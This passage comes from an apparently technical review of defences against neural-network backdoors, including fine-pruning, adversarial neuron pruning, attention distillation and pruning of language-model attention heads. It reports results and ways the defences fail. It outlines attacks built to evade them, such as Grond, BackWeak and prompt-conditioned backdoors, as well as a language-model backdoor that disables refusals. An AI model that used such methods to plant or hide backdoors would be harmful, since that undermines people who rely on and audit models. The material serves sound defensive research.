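where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match, and a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the authors' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 0.03. The experiments agreed: when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared.

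The formula cannot explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data. The language-model experiments also used only two small models, almost always with LoRA.

Fine-tuning is risky for a defender if the supposedly clean data contains undetected poison. A test run on only the suspicious examples could reveal no problem, but the genuine examples might then provide the contrast the model needs to learn the backdoor. A handful of poisoned examples would probably not be enough, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 even alongside 100,000 clean ones.

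## Fine-pruning: removing dormant neurons, then retraining

Fine-tuning cannot change a neuron that outputs zero on all the clean data, so it may leave a backdoor's neurons unchanged. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, deletes these dormant neurons, then fine-tunes the rest. In the earlier two-neuron network, neuron B outputs zero on every clean stop sign, so a defender would remove it first. The score 4A − 10B then becomes 4A, and the network recognises a stickered stop sign with the same 98.2% confidence as a clean one.

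### The algorithm

The defender first decides how much clean accuracy to give up, then works through these steps:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the smaller network's accuracy on the validation images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below the limit.
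5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

A "neuron" here, which later papers often call a channel, is a whole filter and the map of activations it produces. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect. The first four steps involve no training. The fifth took a few minutes on their graphics processors, whereas training their speech network, AlexNet, from scratch can take more than six days.

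Pruning goes through three rough phases. It first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) stay the same. It then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the ASR falls while clean accuracy stays level. Finally, it removes neurons that the network needs for clean inputs, and clean accuracy drops.

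A defender who does not have the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which looks the same in the first two phases. In Liu and colleagues' three networks, the ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A defender who stopped at half because accuracy was intact would have kept the backdoor. The stopping rule is therefore to prune too far deliberately, continuing until clean accuracy falls, in the hope that the second phase is over by then.

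### Faces, speech and traffic signs

The first network tested was the face recogniser from the sunglasses attack, which identified 1,283 people. The second recognised spoken digits, and adding a noise pattern to the recording made it answer with the next digit up. The third sorted traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a Post-it note on the sign made it choose either of the two wrong categories.

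The traffic-sign attack has no single target label, so its ASR needs a different definition:

ASR = 1 − A_triggered / A_clean

where the two terms are the network's accuracy on triggered and on clean signs. Any mistake on a triggered sign counts in the attacker's favour, which makes the defender's task harder.

Pruning alone, stopped once accuracy had fallen by more than four percentage points, cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues then compared fine-tuning alone with the full procedure:

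| Network | No defence: accuracy / ASR | Fine-tuning: accuracy / ASR | Fine-pruning: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

The speech result shows the method at its best. ASR fell from 77% to 2%, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On traffic signs, ASR was still 28.8%, so the repaired network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. For faces, fine-tuning worked just as well without pruning, so dormant neurons cannot have protected that backdoor from fine-tuning.

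### When clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons

Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, but a trigger can also work by switching off a neuron that clean inputs switch on. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, C = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), where x₁ marks a stop sign and x₂ the sticker, as before. Its score for "stop sign" over "speed limit" is 8C − 4. A clean stop sign scores 4, while a stickered one scores −4, the same as a genuine speed-limit sign. If the defender removes C, every sign scores −4, so the network can no longer recognise stop signs and the attack still succeeds.

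Liu and colleagues tested networks that used the same neurons for clean and backdoor behaviour. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were inactive on both clean and backdoored inputs. Removing them had no effect on the backdoor, and further pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four. For traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high even as accuracy fell.

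Fine-tuning after pruning restored the defence's effectiveness. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR to zero for faces, with 97.7% accuracy, and for speech, with 98.6% accuracy. For traffic signs, it reduced the ASR to 36.6%. Liu and colleagues argue that clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so those neurons receive gradients and fine-tuning can change them. This leaves an attacker with a dilemma, because pruning deletes a backdoor in dormant neurons and fine-tuning can alter one in active neurons.

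That explanation does not account for the speech result, where fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 52% and fine-pruning left 0%. If pruning had removed only irrelevant neurons, it should have made no difference. Perhaps it also removed some of the shared neurons, giving fine-tuning more damage to repair. That would fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning hardly changes a network whose loss is already low.

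Fine-tuning may also fail to repair a neuron that receives a gradient. In the one-neuron example, clean stop signs activate C, but x₂ is zero on all of them, so the weight that makes the sticker work has no gradient. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the more general problem that an attacker might supply weights from which fine-tuning settles at a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because the defender would in effect be starting again from random weights, but they did not know how much would be needed.

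Shared neurons also occur when the attacker makes no special effort to create them. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from networks with six common backdoors. They measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised both losses, so no rule that keeps or deletes whole filters can cleanly separate normal classification from the backdoor in such a network.

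Clean-label attacks seem especially likely to produce this overlap. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested one on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning with up to a four-point loss in accuracy left the ASR unchanged in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network, and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for the target class, so that no spare, dormant neurons form. The experiment omitted fine-tuning, so the full method might still remove the backdoor.

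Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, found the same pattern when the poison came from an image generator. The generator's pictures of one class contained a hidden trigger, and a classifier trained on a mix of real and generated pictures inherited the backdoor. The backdoor's two versions had ASRs of 63.7% and 46.5% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Lu and colleagues pruned the classifier's least active neurons step by step, but no level of pruning gave both high clean accuracy and a low ASR. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports a similar result for another clean-label attack, whose ASR dropped clearly only after pruning had badly damaged accuracy.

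A backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly can also survive fine-pruning. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) applied the method to a vision transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as a language model. The backdoor's neurons were active on clean images, so they were not among the first pruned. Pruning reached its stopping point after removing only 3.49% of the eligible neurons. By then, accuracy had fallen by 4.52 points and the backdoor was still in place.

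### Looking for sensitive neurons

Later methods rank neurons by something other than their average activation. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, noticed that small changes to a network's weights and biases do more harm if the network has a backdoor. A backdoored network changed in this way also tends to predict the target label, even without the trigger. They suggest this happens because a backdoor neuron with an output near zero may need only a small change to become active.

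Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for the neurons responsible. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

min_m [α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)]

L is the loss on clean data, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor. The disturbances δ and ξ range from −ε to ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that increase the loss when disturbed. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4 and α to 0.2, then deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. They did not change the biases or the other neurons, and they did no fine-tuning.

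Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) needs little data because it learns few values. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 96.44 points across six attacks and reduced accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning with the same images lowered the ASR by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00 points.

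ANP can miss a completely silent neuron, as can sharpness-aware fine-tuning. In the two-neuron network, the sum inside B is −1 on a clean stop sign, and a 40% disturbance raises it only to −0.6. B stays silent, so its mask never changes, although the original pruning rule would delete B immediately.

A more thorough search for harmful disturbances made the defence worse against the Blended attack, raising the ASR from 0.46% after one search step to 31.34% after ten. According to Wu and Wang, a strong search makes too many ordinary neurons look suspicious. A defender could not see this happening, because clean accuracy was slightly higher after ten steps than after one.

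Xu and colleagues, who proposed the utility floor, tested ANP as a real defender could use it. They pruned as much as possible while keeping the accuracy loss on the defender's own data within two points. This removed the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases and left an average ASR of 51%. When they pruned a fixed 20% of neurons instead, they removed the backdoor in 5 of 8 cases, but accuracy fell by an average of 7.67 points and two of the eight models became useless. As in the original method, a limit on accuracy loss can stop the pruning before it removes the backdoor.

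### Pruning without any data

A trigger is usually a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore looked for channels that can greatly amplify small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. For channel k in layer l, the constant is at most

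‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is again the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds nothing to the product.

All channels in a layer share the terms for the earlier layers, so a defender can ignore them and compare the channels' own weights. In practice, the method arranges each channel's weights as a matrix W_k and deletes the channel if

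σ(W_k) > μ + us

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. For example, if the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, a setting of u = 3 removes every channel above 1.6. The calculation uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the real trigger changed each channel's activation. In a BadNets model, the channels that changed most tended to have unusually high bounds. Pruning the high-bound channels on CIFAR-10 cut the average ASR across seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. Fine-pruning, using 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet, left average ASRs of 39.29% and 47.21%.

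The defender still has to choose u. Values of 3 to 4 worked on most of the networks Zheng and colleagues tried, but VGG-16 did best at about 9, which did not suit the others. When u came close to zero, the method deleted nearly every channel, and for some attacks the ASR rose to 100%. A network this damaged can give every image the same label, which may happen to be the attacker's.

Li and colleagues looked for filters with large weights that contribute little to clean accuracy. Pruning meant to shrink a network usually removes filters with small weights instead. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, their method left an average ASR of 4.03% across ten attacks, and accuracy fell from about 92.9% to 92.2%. It did less well when the attacker had poisoned only 250 images. The ASR for BadNets was 10.40%, and accuracy fell from 92.35% to 85.76%.

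Most of these comparisons use fine-pruning as an older baseline, and its results vary widely between them. The following tests all used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of nearly 100% before the repair.

| Source | Clean images | Accuracy of BadNets model, before → after | BadNets ASR after | Blended ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 500 | 93.73% → 92.18% | 5.34% | 65.39% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 93.86% → 92.18% | 2.97% | 3.24% |
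| Li and colleagues | 500 | 92.43% → 81.45% | 25.31% | 76.44% |
| Xu and Koffas | 2,500 | 93.13% → 92.42% | 71.71% | 99.99% |

The researchers trained the backdoored models and tuned the defence differently, and those choices evidently matter more here than the amount of clean data. The size of a new method's advantage over fine-pruning in one paper is therefore weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

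### Invertible masks

An ordinary pruning mask shows only whether the network still works without certain neurons. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also tested the opposite case, in which the backdoor's neurons stay and the neurons most important to clean inputs go. Each neuron has two learned values between 0 and 1, a and s, which determine its normal mask m and inverse mask m̄:

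m = g(a) + s g(1 − a)
m̄ = g(1 − a) + s g(a)

The function g is close to 0 for inputs below one half and close to 1 above it. Exactly one of the two masks keeps the neuron if s is 0, and both keep it if s is 1. Most neurons should be shared, since otherwise the masks would have to divide the network into two halves, each with working neurons in every layer.

The method first uses clean images to find masks for which the normally masked network agrees with the original network and the inversely masked one does not. It then alternates between two steps:

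1. For each clean image, find a change that makes the original network alter its answer and makes the inversely masked network give the same new answer.
2. Adjust the masks so that the normally masked network still gives the original answer for the changed image.

The inversely masked network lacks the neurons most important to clean images, so changes that make it misclassify images are likely to work through the backdoor. The defender uses these changes in place of the trigger, which the defender does not have. In the experiments, the ASR after repair tended to be lower when more of the changed images ended up in the attacker's target class.

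Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. With 100 clean images per class, invertible masks gave a median ASR of 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for ANP and 12.4% for fine-pruning. Dunnett and colleagues describe the extra loss of accuracy as marginal, but they report a median reduction of 6.5%, against 0.4% for fine-pruning and none for ANP. With only two images per class, the median ASR for invertible masks was still 5.6%, but the accuracy loss rose to 17.3%. FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware form of fine-tuning, did better on both measures with 100 images per class, with a median ASR of 3.3% and no loss of accuracy.

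The masks had a clearer advantage in restoring the right answers on triggered images when data was scarce. With two images per class, they scored 38.9 on Dunnett and colleagues' measure of the remaining shortfall, where lower is better, compared with 55.3 for FT-SAM. In a small trial on vision transformers, the ASR ended below 7% for BadNets and near zero for BPP, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, but stayed between 67% and 74% for Input-Aware.

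### Attention heads in language models

The layers of a language model contain attention heads, small units that combine information from different words. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried removing the heads that mattered least for processing clean text. They used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic style triggered another.

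The simplest of the six ways to choose heads follows the same reasoning as fine-pruning. It fine-tunes the model on clean reviews and scores each head by the size of the loss gradient for part of its weights. It then removes the lowest-scoring heads in small groups, stopping before validation accuracy falls below 85%. It applies the same cuts to the original suspect model and fine-tunes that. The other five include random removal and a program that learns by trial and error which heads to cut.

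Chapagain and colleagues measured how often the model classified negative reviews with the trigger as positive. For the sentence-structure trigger, this rate fell from 41.73% after plain fine-tuning to 31.71% with gradient-based pruning. For the style trigger, the trial-and-error method lowered it from 35.37% to 28.11%. Accuracy stayed between about 91% and 93%.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate achieved much of this improvement without pruning, giving 33.35% and 28.22%. The best pruning methods improved on these results by only 1.6 and 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. None of the six methods removed either backdoor, since more than a quarter of the triggered reviews still received the wrong label.

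*ToxScreen* (2026) found that the outcome depends on what the backdoor does. It tested five pruning strategies on language models, from deleting whole attention heads to deleting individual weights at random, and removed up to 90% of the targeted parts. Removing whole components worked against a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and weakened the backdoor faster than the model's general ability. Removing individual weights across the whole model reduced the ASR to about 2%, but the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

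A second backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. *ToxScreen* concludes that this backdoor was spread at least as widely through the model as its general abilities, which would leave no small, separate part for pruning to remove.

Other language-model backdoors might be easier to isolate. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor for AI agents that uses neurons with little measurable effect on ordinary tasks. Those neurons are natural candidates for pruning, but the paper notes that this does not establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

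### Backdoors that leave little trace in the weights

All the pruning rules need backdoor neurons to differ from the others in a way a defender can measure. Xu and Koffas tested whether they do by measuring how much each of 512 neurons changed when the real triggers appeared. Earlier attacks, including those with invisible triggers, left a few neurons that reacted far more strongly than the rest. On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 earlier attacks failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence.

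Their own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor over many neurons instead. The next table gives the ASR after each of four pruning defences when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes a network unlearn its clean task and then relearn it, which can expose neurons that serve only the backdoor. Narcissus is an earlier clean-label attack.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | ANP | Channel Lipschitzness | RNP |
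|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% |
| BadNets | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% |
| Narcissus | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% |
| Grond | 99.73% | 94.01% | 87.89% | 85.22% |

Grond's ASR was 98.04% before any defence, so fine-pruning left it slightly higher. The defences lowered clean accuracy by an average of about one point, from 93.43% to 92.41%, but removed little of the backdoor. The Lipschitz method, for example, may fail because it deletes channels that lie far above the average for their layer, and a backdoor spread over many channels may leave none that far above it.

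The result also held on larger images, with an ASR of 93.83% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet after pruning by channel Lipschitzness. As designed, Grond requires an attacker who controls the training process, such as a dishonest training service or model supplier. However, the Narcissus results show that poisoned data alone can also defeat several pruning rules.

Pruning could even activate a backdoor. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks that stay dormant in the original model and activate only after someone compresses it, by pruning it or storing its weights at lower precision. A defender who tested such a model before pruning might find no sign of a backdoor, even with the right trigger.

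## Neural attention distillation: copying a cleaner model's attention

Pruning methods have to decide which neurons carry the backdoor. Neural attention distillation (NAD) skips that decision. The defender makes a cleaner copy of the suspect model, then trains the suspect model to respond to the same parts of each picture as the copy does. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced it as a two-step procedure:

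1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the trusted data. The copy becomes the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
2. Return to the original suspect model, the student. Train it on the same data to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

Distillation means training one network to imitate another. Engineers mostly use it to compress a large network into a small one, but in NAD the teacher is normally the same size as the student and starts from the same weights. Fine-tuning the teacher often leaves much of the backdoor in place, so the student may be imitating a model that still has one.

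### What the student copies

NAD takes the activations of all the channels in a convolutional layer, squares them and adds them up at each position in the picture, which leaves a single grid:

A(F)_{hw} = Σ_c |F_{c,hw}|²

Here F_{c,hw} is the activation of channel c at row h and column w. A large entry in this attention map means the layer responds strongly at that position. When Li and colleagues plotted a backdoored network's maps for a triggered image, the large entries were at the trigger's position.

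In NAD, the defender computes attention maps during the repair to summarise the network's activations. The network itself never uses these maps, unlike the attention heads in transformers such as language models, which are part of the network's calculation.

For each layer it compares, NAD measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

d(F_T, F_S) = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

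where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing each map by its own size means that only the pattern counts. If every activation in the student doubled, the distance would stay the same.

Take an invented layer with two channels and a grid of two by two positions. On one clean picture the activations, read row by row, are:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Attention map | Map divided by its size |
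|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Student | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 |

Both maps have size √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. After dividing each by 5, they differ by 0.6 in both the top left and bottom right corners, so the distance is √(0.36 + 0.36) ≈ 0.85. Training pushes the student to respond less in the bottom right corner and more in the top left.

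The full loss adds these distances to the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy):

L = E[ CE(f_S(x), y) + β Σ_l d(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x)) ]

The sum runs over the layers compared, and β sets the weight given to imitation. At β = 0, the loss is the same as in plain fine-tuning. Li and colleagues sometimes used very large values, such as 10,000 and 20,000 in one set of tests. As the formula is written, a β of 10,000 would turn the distance of 0.85 into a penalty of about 8,500, while the classification loss on an image the network already gets right might be 0.02, so imitation dominates the training. Raising β further eventually ruins the model, and at 50,000 a repaired network lost more than half its accuracy.

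Because the attention map adds up the channels, the teacher and student can have different numbers of them. But the map shows only how active the layer is at each position, not which channels are responsible, so a student could match the teacher's map perfectly on clean images and still contain a channel that detects the trigger.

### The 2021 experiment

Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small 16-layer image network against six attacks, each of which poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data. Five of the attacks used CIFAR-10, and the sixth, Refool, used German traffic signs. Refool's trigger looks like a reflection in a window. SIG overlays a faint pattern of waves, and the Trojan attack uses a small square that the attacker computes from the network. They gave every defence the same clean data, 5% of the training set.

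| Attack | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, NAD | Clean accuracy, before → after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.77% | 85.65% → 81.17% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 19.63% | 81.24% → 79.16% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 4.04% | 84.95% → 81.68% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 9.18% | 82.43% → 80.34% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 2.52% | 84.36% → 81.95% |
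| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 3.18% | 82.38% → 80.73% |
| Mean | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 7.22% | 83.50% → 80.83% |

NAD had a lower ASR than fine-tuning and fine-pruning on every attack. It also lost no more accuracy than they did; mean accuracy was 80.61% after fine-tuning and 80.50% after fine-pruning. A fourth method, mode connectivity repair, searches for a better model along a path between two sets of weights. It matched NAD on BadNets and SIG, but its mean ASR was 25.59%.

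Fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found when they introduced fine-pruning. Li and colleagues suspect this is because their network is small. Its last convolutional layer has only 64 channels, so the backdoor probably shares most of them with normal classification. They also chose how much to prune by matching NAD's accuracy instead of using Liu and colleagues' stopping rule.

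The comparison favours NAD in one respect, because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. A real defender could not do that without knowing the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This rule needs only clean data, but the main results do not show how well it works, because the researchers knew the attacks when they tuned β.

NAD worked much better with more clean data. With 20% of the training set, it brought the ASR close to zero. With 1%, the ASR was still 35.93% and accuracy fell by 4.69 points. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects NAD and puts the trigger in the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, so that the attention map hardly shifts. With the most visible version of this trigger, the ASR was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD, which lowered accuracy by about three points.

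### How a student can end up cleaner than its teacher

After fine-tuning, the clean-label attack still had an ASR of 75.08%, so the teacher in that test had presumably kept most of its backdoor. The student nevertheless ended with an ASR of 9.18%.

Using attention maps may partly explain why the method removes backdoors. When Li and colleagues instead made the student match the teacher's raw activations channel by channel, the BadNets backdoor survived with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps in the same test. They argue that a map combines the activity of backdoor neurons and ordinary neurons, so the backdoor neurons receive a gradient even when clean images do not activate them. But their formula squares each activation F, and the slope of F² is 2F, so a completely inactive neuron receives no gradient from the map. The argument works better for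 neurons that clean images activate weakly.

The course of training suggests another explanation, that the student first forgets and then recovers, much as a network does under Super-FT. The student's learning rate starts at 0.1, and in the BadNets test its accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% in the first epoch, while the ASR fell to 1.36%. By the fifth epoch accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR was 4.21%. The high learning rate cannot fully explain this result, because plain fine-tuning with the same settings left an ASR of 17.18%. Perhaps the imitation term causes some of the early damage, then speeds up the recovery by training the student to match how the teacher processes clean images.

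In a run of 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out data levels off, at around the fifth epoch. Repeating the whole procedure did not help, and sometimes raised the attack success rate by about two points.

Another of their tests gives some idea of how noisy such results are. They compared maps that add up the channels with maps that average them. Averaging divides every entry by the number of channels, but the normalisation cancels that out, so the two versions have the same loss. With plain absolute activations, adding gave an ASR of 6.89% after five epochs and averaging gave 12.28%. This gap of about five points is most likely chance, so rankings based on smaller gaps from single runs may be unreliable.

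### How much depends on the teacher

A defender who distrusts the fine-tuned copy can instead train a teacher from scratch on the clean data, so that it is never exposed to the trigger. Li and colleagues trained five such teachers, of various depths and widths, on 5% of CIFAR-10, but they reached only 61% to 65% accuracy. Students distilled from them had an ASR of 2.95% to 4.68% and an accuracy of 74.53% to 79.07%, compared with 4.77% and 81.17% for a student of the usual teacher. Training the teacher from scratch therefore made little difference to the backdoor and lowered the student's accuracy by at least two more points. The teachers' own accuracy also shows what a defender would get by discarding the suspect model and training a new one.

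Whether NAD works at all can depend on the quality of the fine-tuned teacher. Xu and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in 14 separately trained copies of ResNet-18. By their 5% threshold for the ASR, NAD at first failed on all 14, because they had mistakenly fine-tuned the teachers at a learning rate of 0.01, which left the backdoors intact. When they rebuilt the teachers at a rate of 0.05, NAD succeeded on 13 of the 14, and the remaining model had an ASR of 13.8%.

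Their other runs make it possible to see what the distillation adds:

| Repair | Successes | Mean ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| NAD, teacher at 0.05, student at 0.01 | 13 of 14 | 2.2% |

The student trained for ten epochs at the lower learning rate. Fine-tuning alone at that rate had removed none of the backdoor, so the removal depended on matching the attention maps of a clean teacher. The teacher's backdoor had also been removed, so the defender could have deployed the teacher instead. In this experiment, NAD removed no more of the backdoor than a good round of fine-tuning, but it preserved more accuracy. On control models with no working backdoor, fine-tuning at the higher rate lowered accuracy by about 4.4 points, and NAD lowered it by about 1.6.

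In practice, a defender cannot measure the teacher's attack success rate, so the safest course is probably to fine-tune the teacher aggressively. Any accuracy the teacher loses matters less than accuracy lost by the deployed model.

NAD can fail even with a good teacher. BackdoorBench runs NAD at a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 epochs. With those settings, NAD left a mean ASR of 1.4% on the benchmark's own BadNets models but 48% on those of Xu and colleagues. The attack and the amount of clean data were the same, but the benchmark had trained its backdoored models for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues had trained theirs for 40 epochs at 0.1. NAD left an ASR of 2.4% when Xu and colleagues copied the benchmark's full training recipe, but 44.3% when they copied only its learning rate. With three models in each test, they could not explain the difference.

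The type of attack matters even more. Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark's versions of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD against four attacks with less conspicuous triggers, including Blended and Refool. Across the three methods, 1 of 69 attempts succeeded. In 2021, NAD had cut the ASR to about 4% for Blended and 3% for Refool. The later tests used a larger network, a lower learning rate and the same settings for every attack. Any of these could explain the difference, but a real defender would also have to use the same settings for every attack.

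### Borrowed teachers

Downloading a teacher model is risky, though a defender with little clean data may be tempted to do it. In *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025), an attacker publishes a backdoored model, expecting somebody to distil it into a smaller one. The attacker doesn't know the student's design or the distillation method, and has no access to the victim's data. The students still acquire the backdoor, even though they train only on clean images.

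The attacker starts with a normal, accurate model and looks for a "weak" trigger, a barely visible change to the picture that has almost no effect on an ordinary model. The attacker then fine-tunes the model to respond to this trigger, using a very low learning rate. Wang and Zhao believe the low rate is essential because it ties the backdoor to the model's normal behaviour, so a student trained on the teacher's answers to clean images learns both. A backdoor learned at a high rate together with the main task becomes separate from it and leaves almost no trace in those answers.

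If they are right, this also helps explain why NAD works against older attacks. Once the first epoch has disrupted the student's backdoor, imitating the teacher on clean images would not restore it, because the backdoor hardly affects the teacher's behaviour on those images. A backdoor designed to faintly affect that behaviour would remove this protection. Wang and Zhao were writing about compression rather than repair, but a defender who used someone else's model as the NAD teacher would take the same kind of risk.

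### Comparing layers with each other

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that this misses how the maps change from layer to layer. Their method, ARGD, treats the maps as the nodes of a graph and joins every pair with an edge. The weight of an edge is the distance between the two maps, after resizing them to the same dimensions:

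E_ij = ‖ Γ(A_i) − Γ(A_j) ‖

where A_i is the map at layer i and Γ does the resizing. The training loss then has three parts besides cross-entropy:

- The node loss is the distance used in NAD, averaged over the layers.
- The edge loss is the average of (E_ij^T − E_ij^S)² over all pairs of layers, where T and S stand for teacher and student.
- The embedding loss compares each student map with the teacher's maps at every depth, and gives more weight to pairs that a small trained component judges to be related.

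The edges use the attention maps before normalisation, so the edge loss can reflect a change in the overall strength of a layer's response, which NAD does not measure. The published loss also has no β to set.

Xia and colleagues used the same kind of small network as the 2021 experiment, the same six attacks and 5% of the data. ARGD left a mean ASR of 2.41% and an accuracy of 80.38%, compared with 5.70% and 79.04% for NAD. The largest reduction in ASR relative to NAD, given in the abstract as 94.85%, was a fall of only 2.21 percentage points, from 2.33% to 0.12% on Blended.

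The more surprising figure in their results is plain fine-tuning's mean ASR of only 6.29%, compared with 37.36% in 2021 under very similar conditions. NAD's lead over fine-tuning fell from 30 points to less than one, and on SIG, NAD did worse than fine-tuning (11.78% against 9.12%). ARGD beat both on every attack, but its advantage over NAD is small compared with the unexplained difference between the two sets of baselines.

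### Backdoors that clean images do not reach

NAD compares teacher and student only on clean images. Two recent attacks keep the backdoor out of reach of such a comparison.

The first concerns visual prompts. A user can adapt a large image classifier to a new task without changing its weights by training a prompt, which is a border of coloured pixels put around each picture. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in the classifier that works only when a picture has both a trained prompt and the trigger. With the trigger alone, the model behaves like a clean one. To plant the backdoor, the attacker alternates between training a prompt, as the victim will later do, and fine-tuning the classifier to misbehave when prompt and trigger occur together.

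Yang and colleagues applied NAD to the classifier, then trained a new prompt for CIFAR-10 and tested the attack. On ResNet-50 the repair achieved nothing and cost a good deal:

| | Before NAD | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
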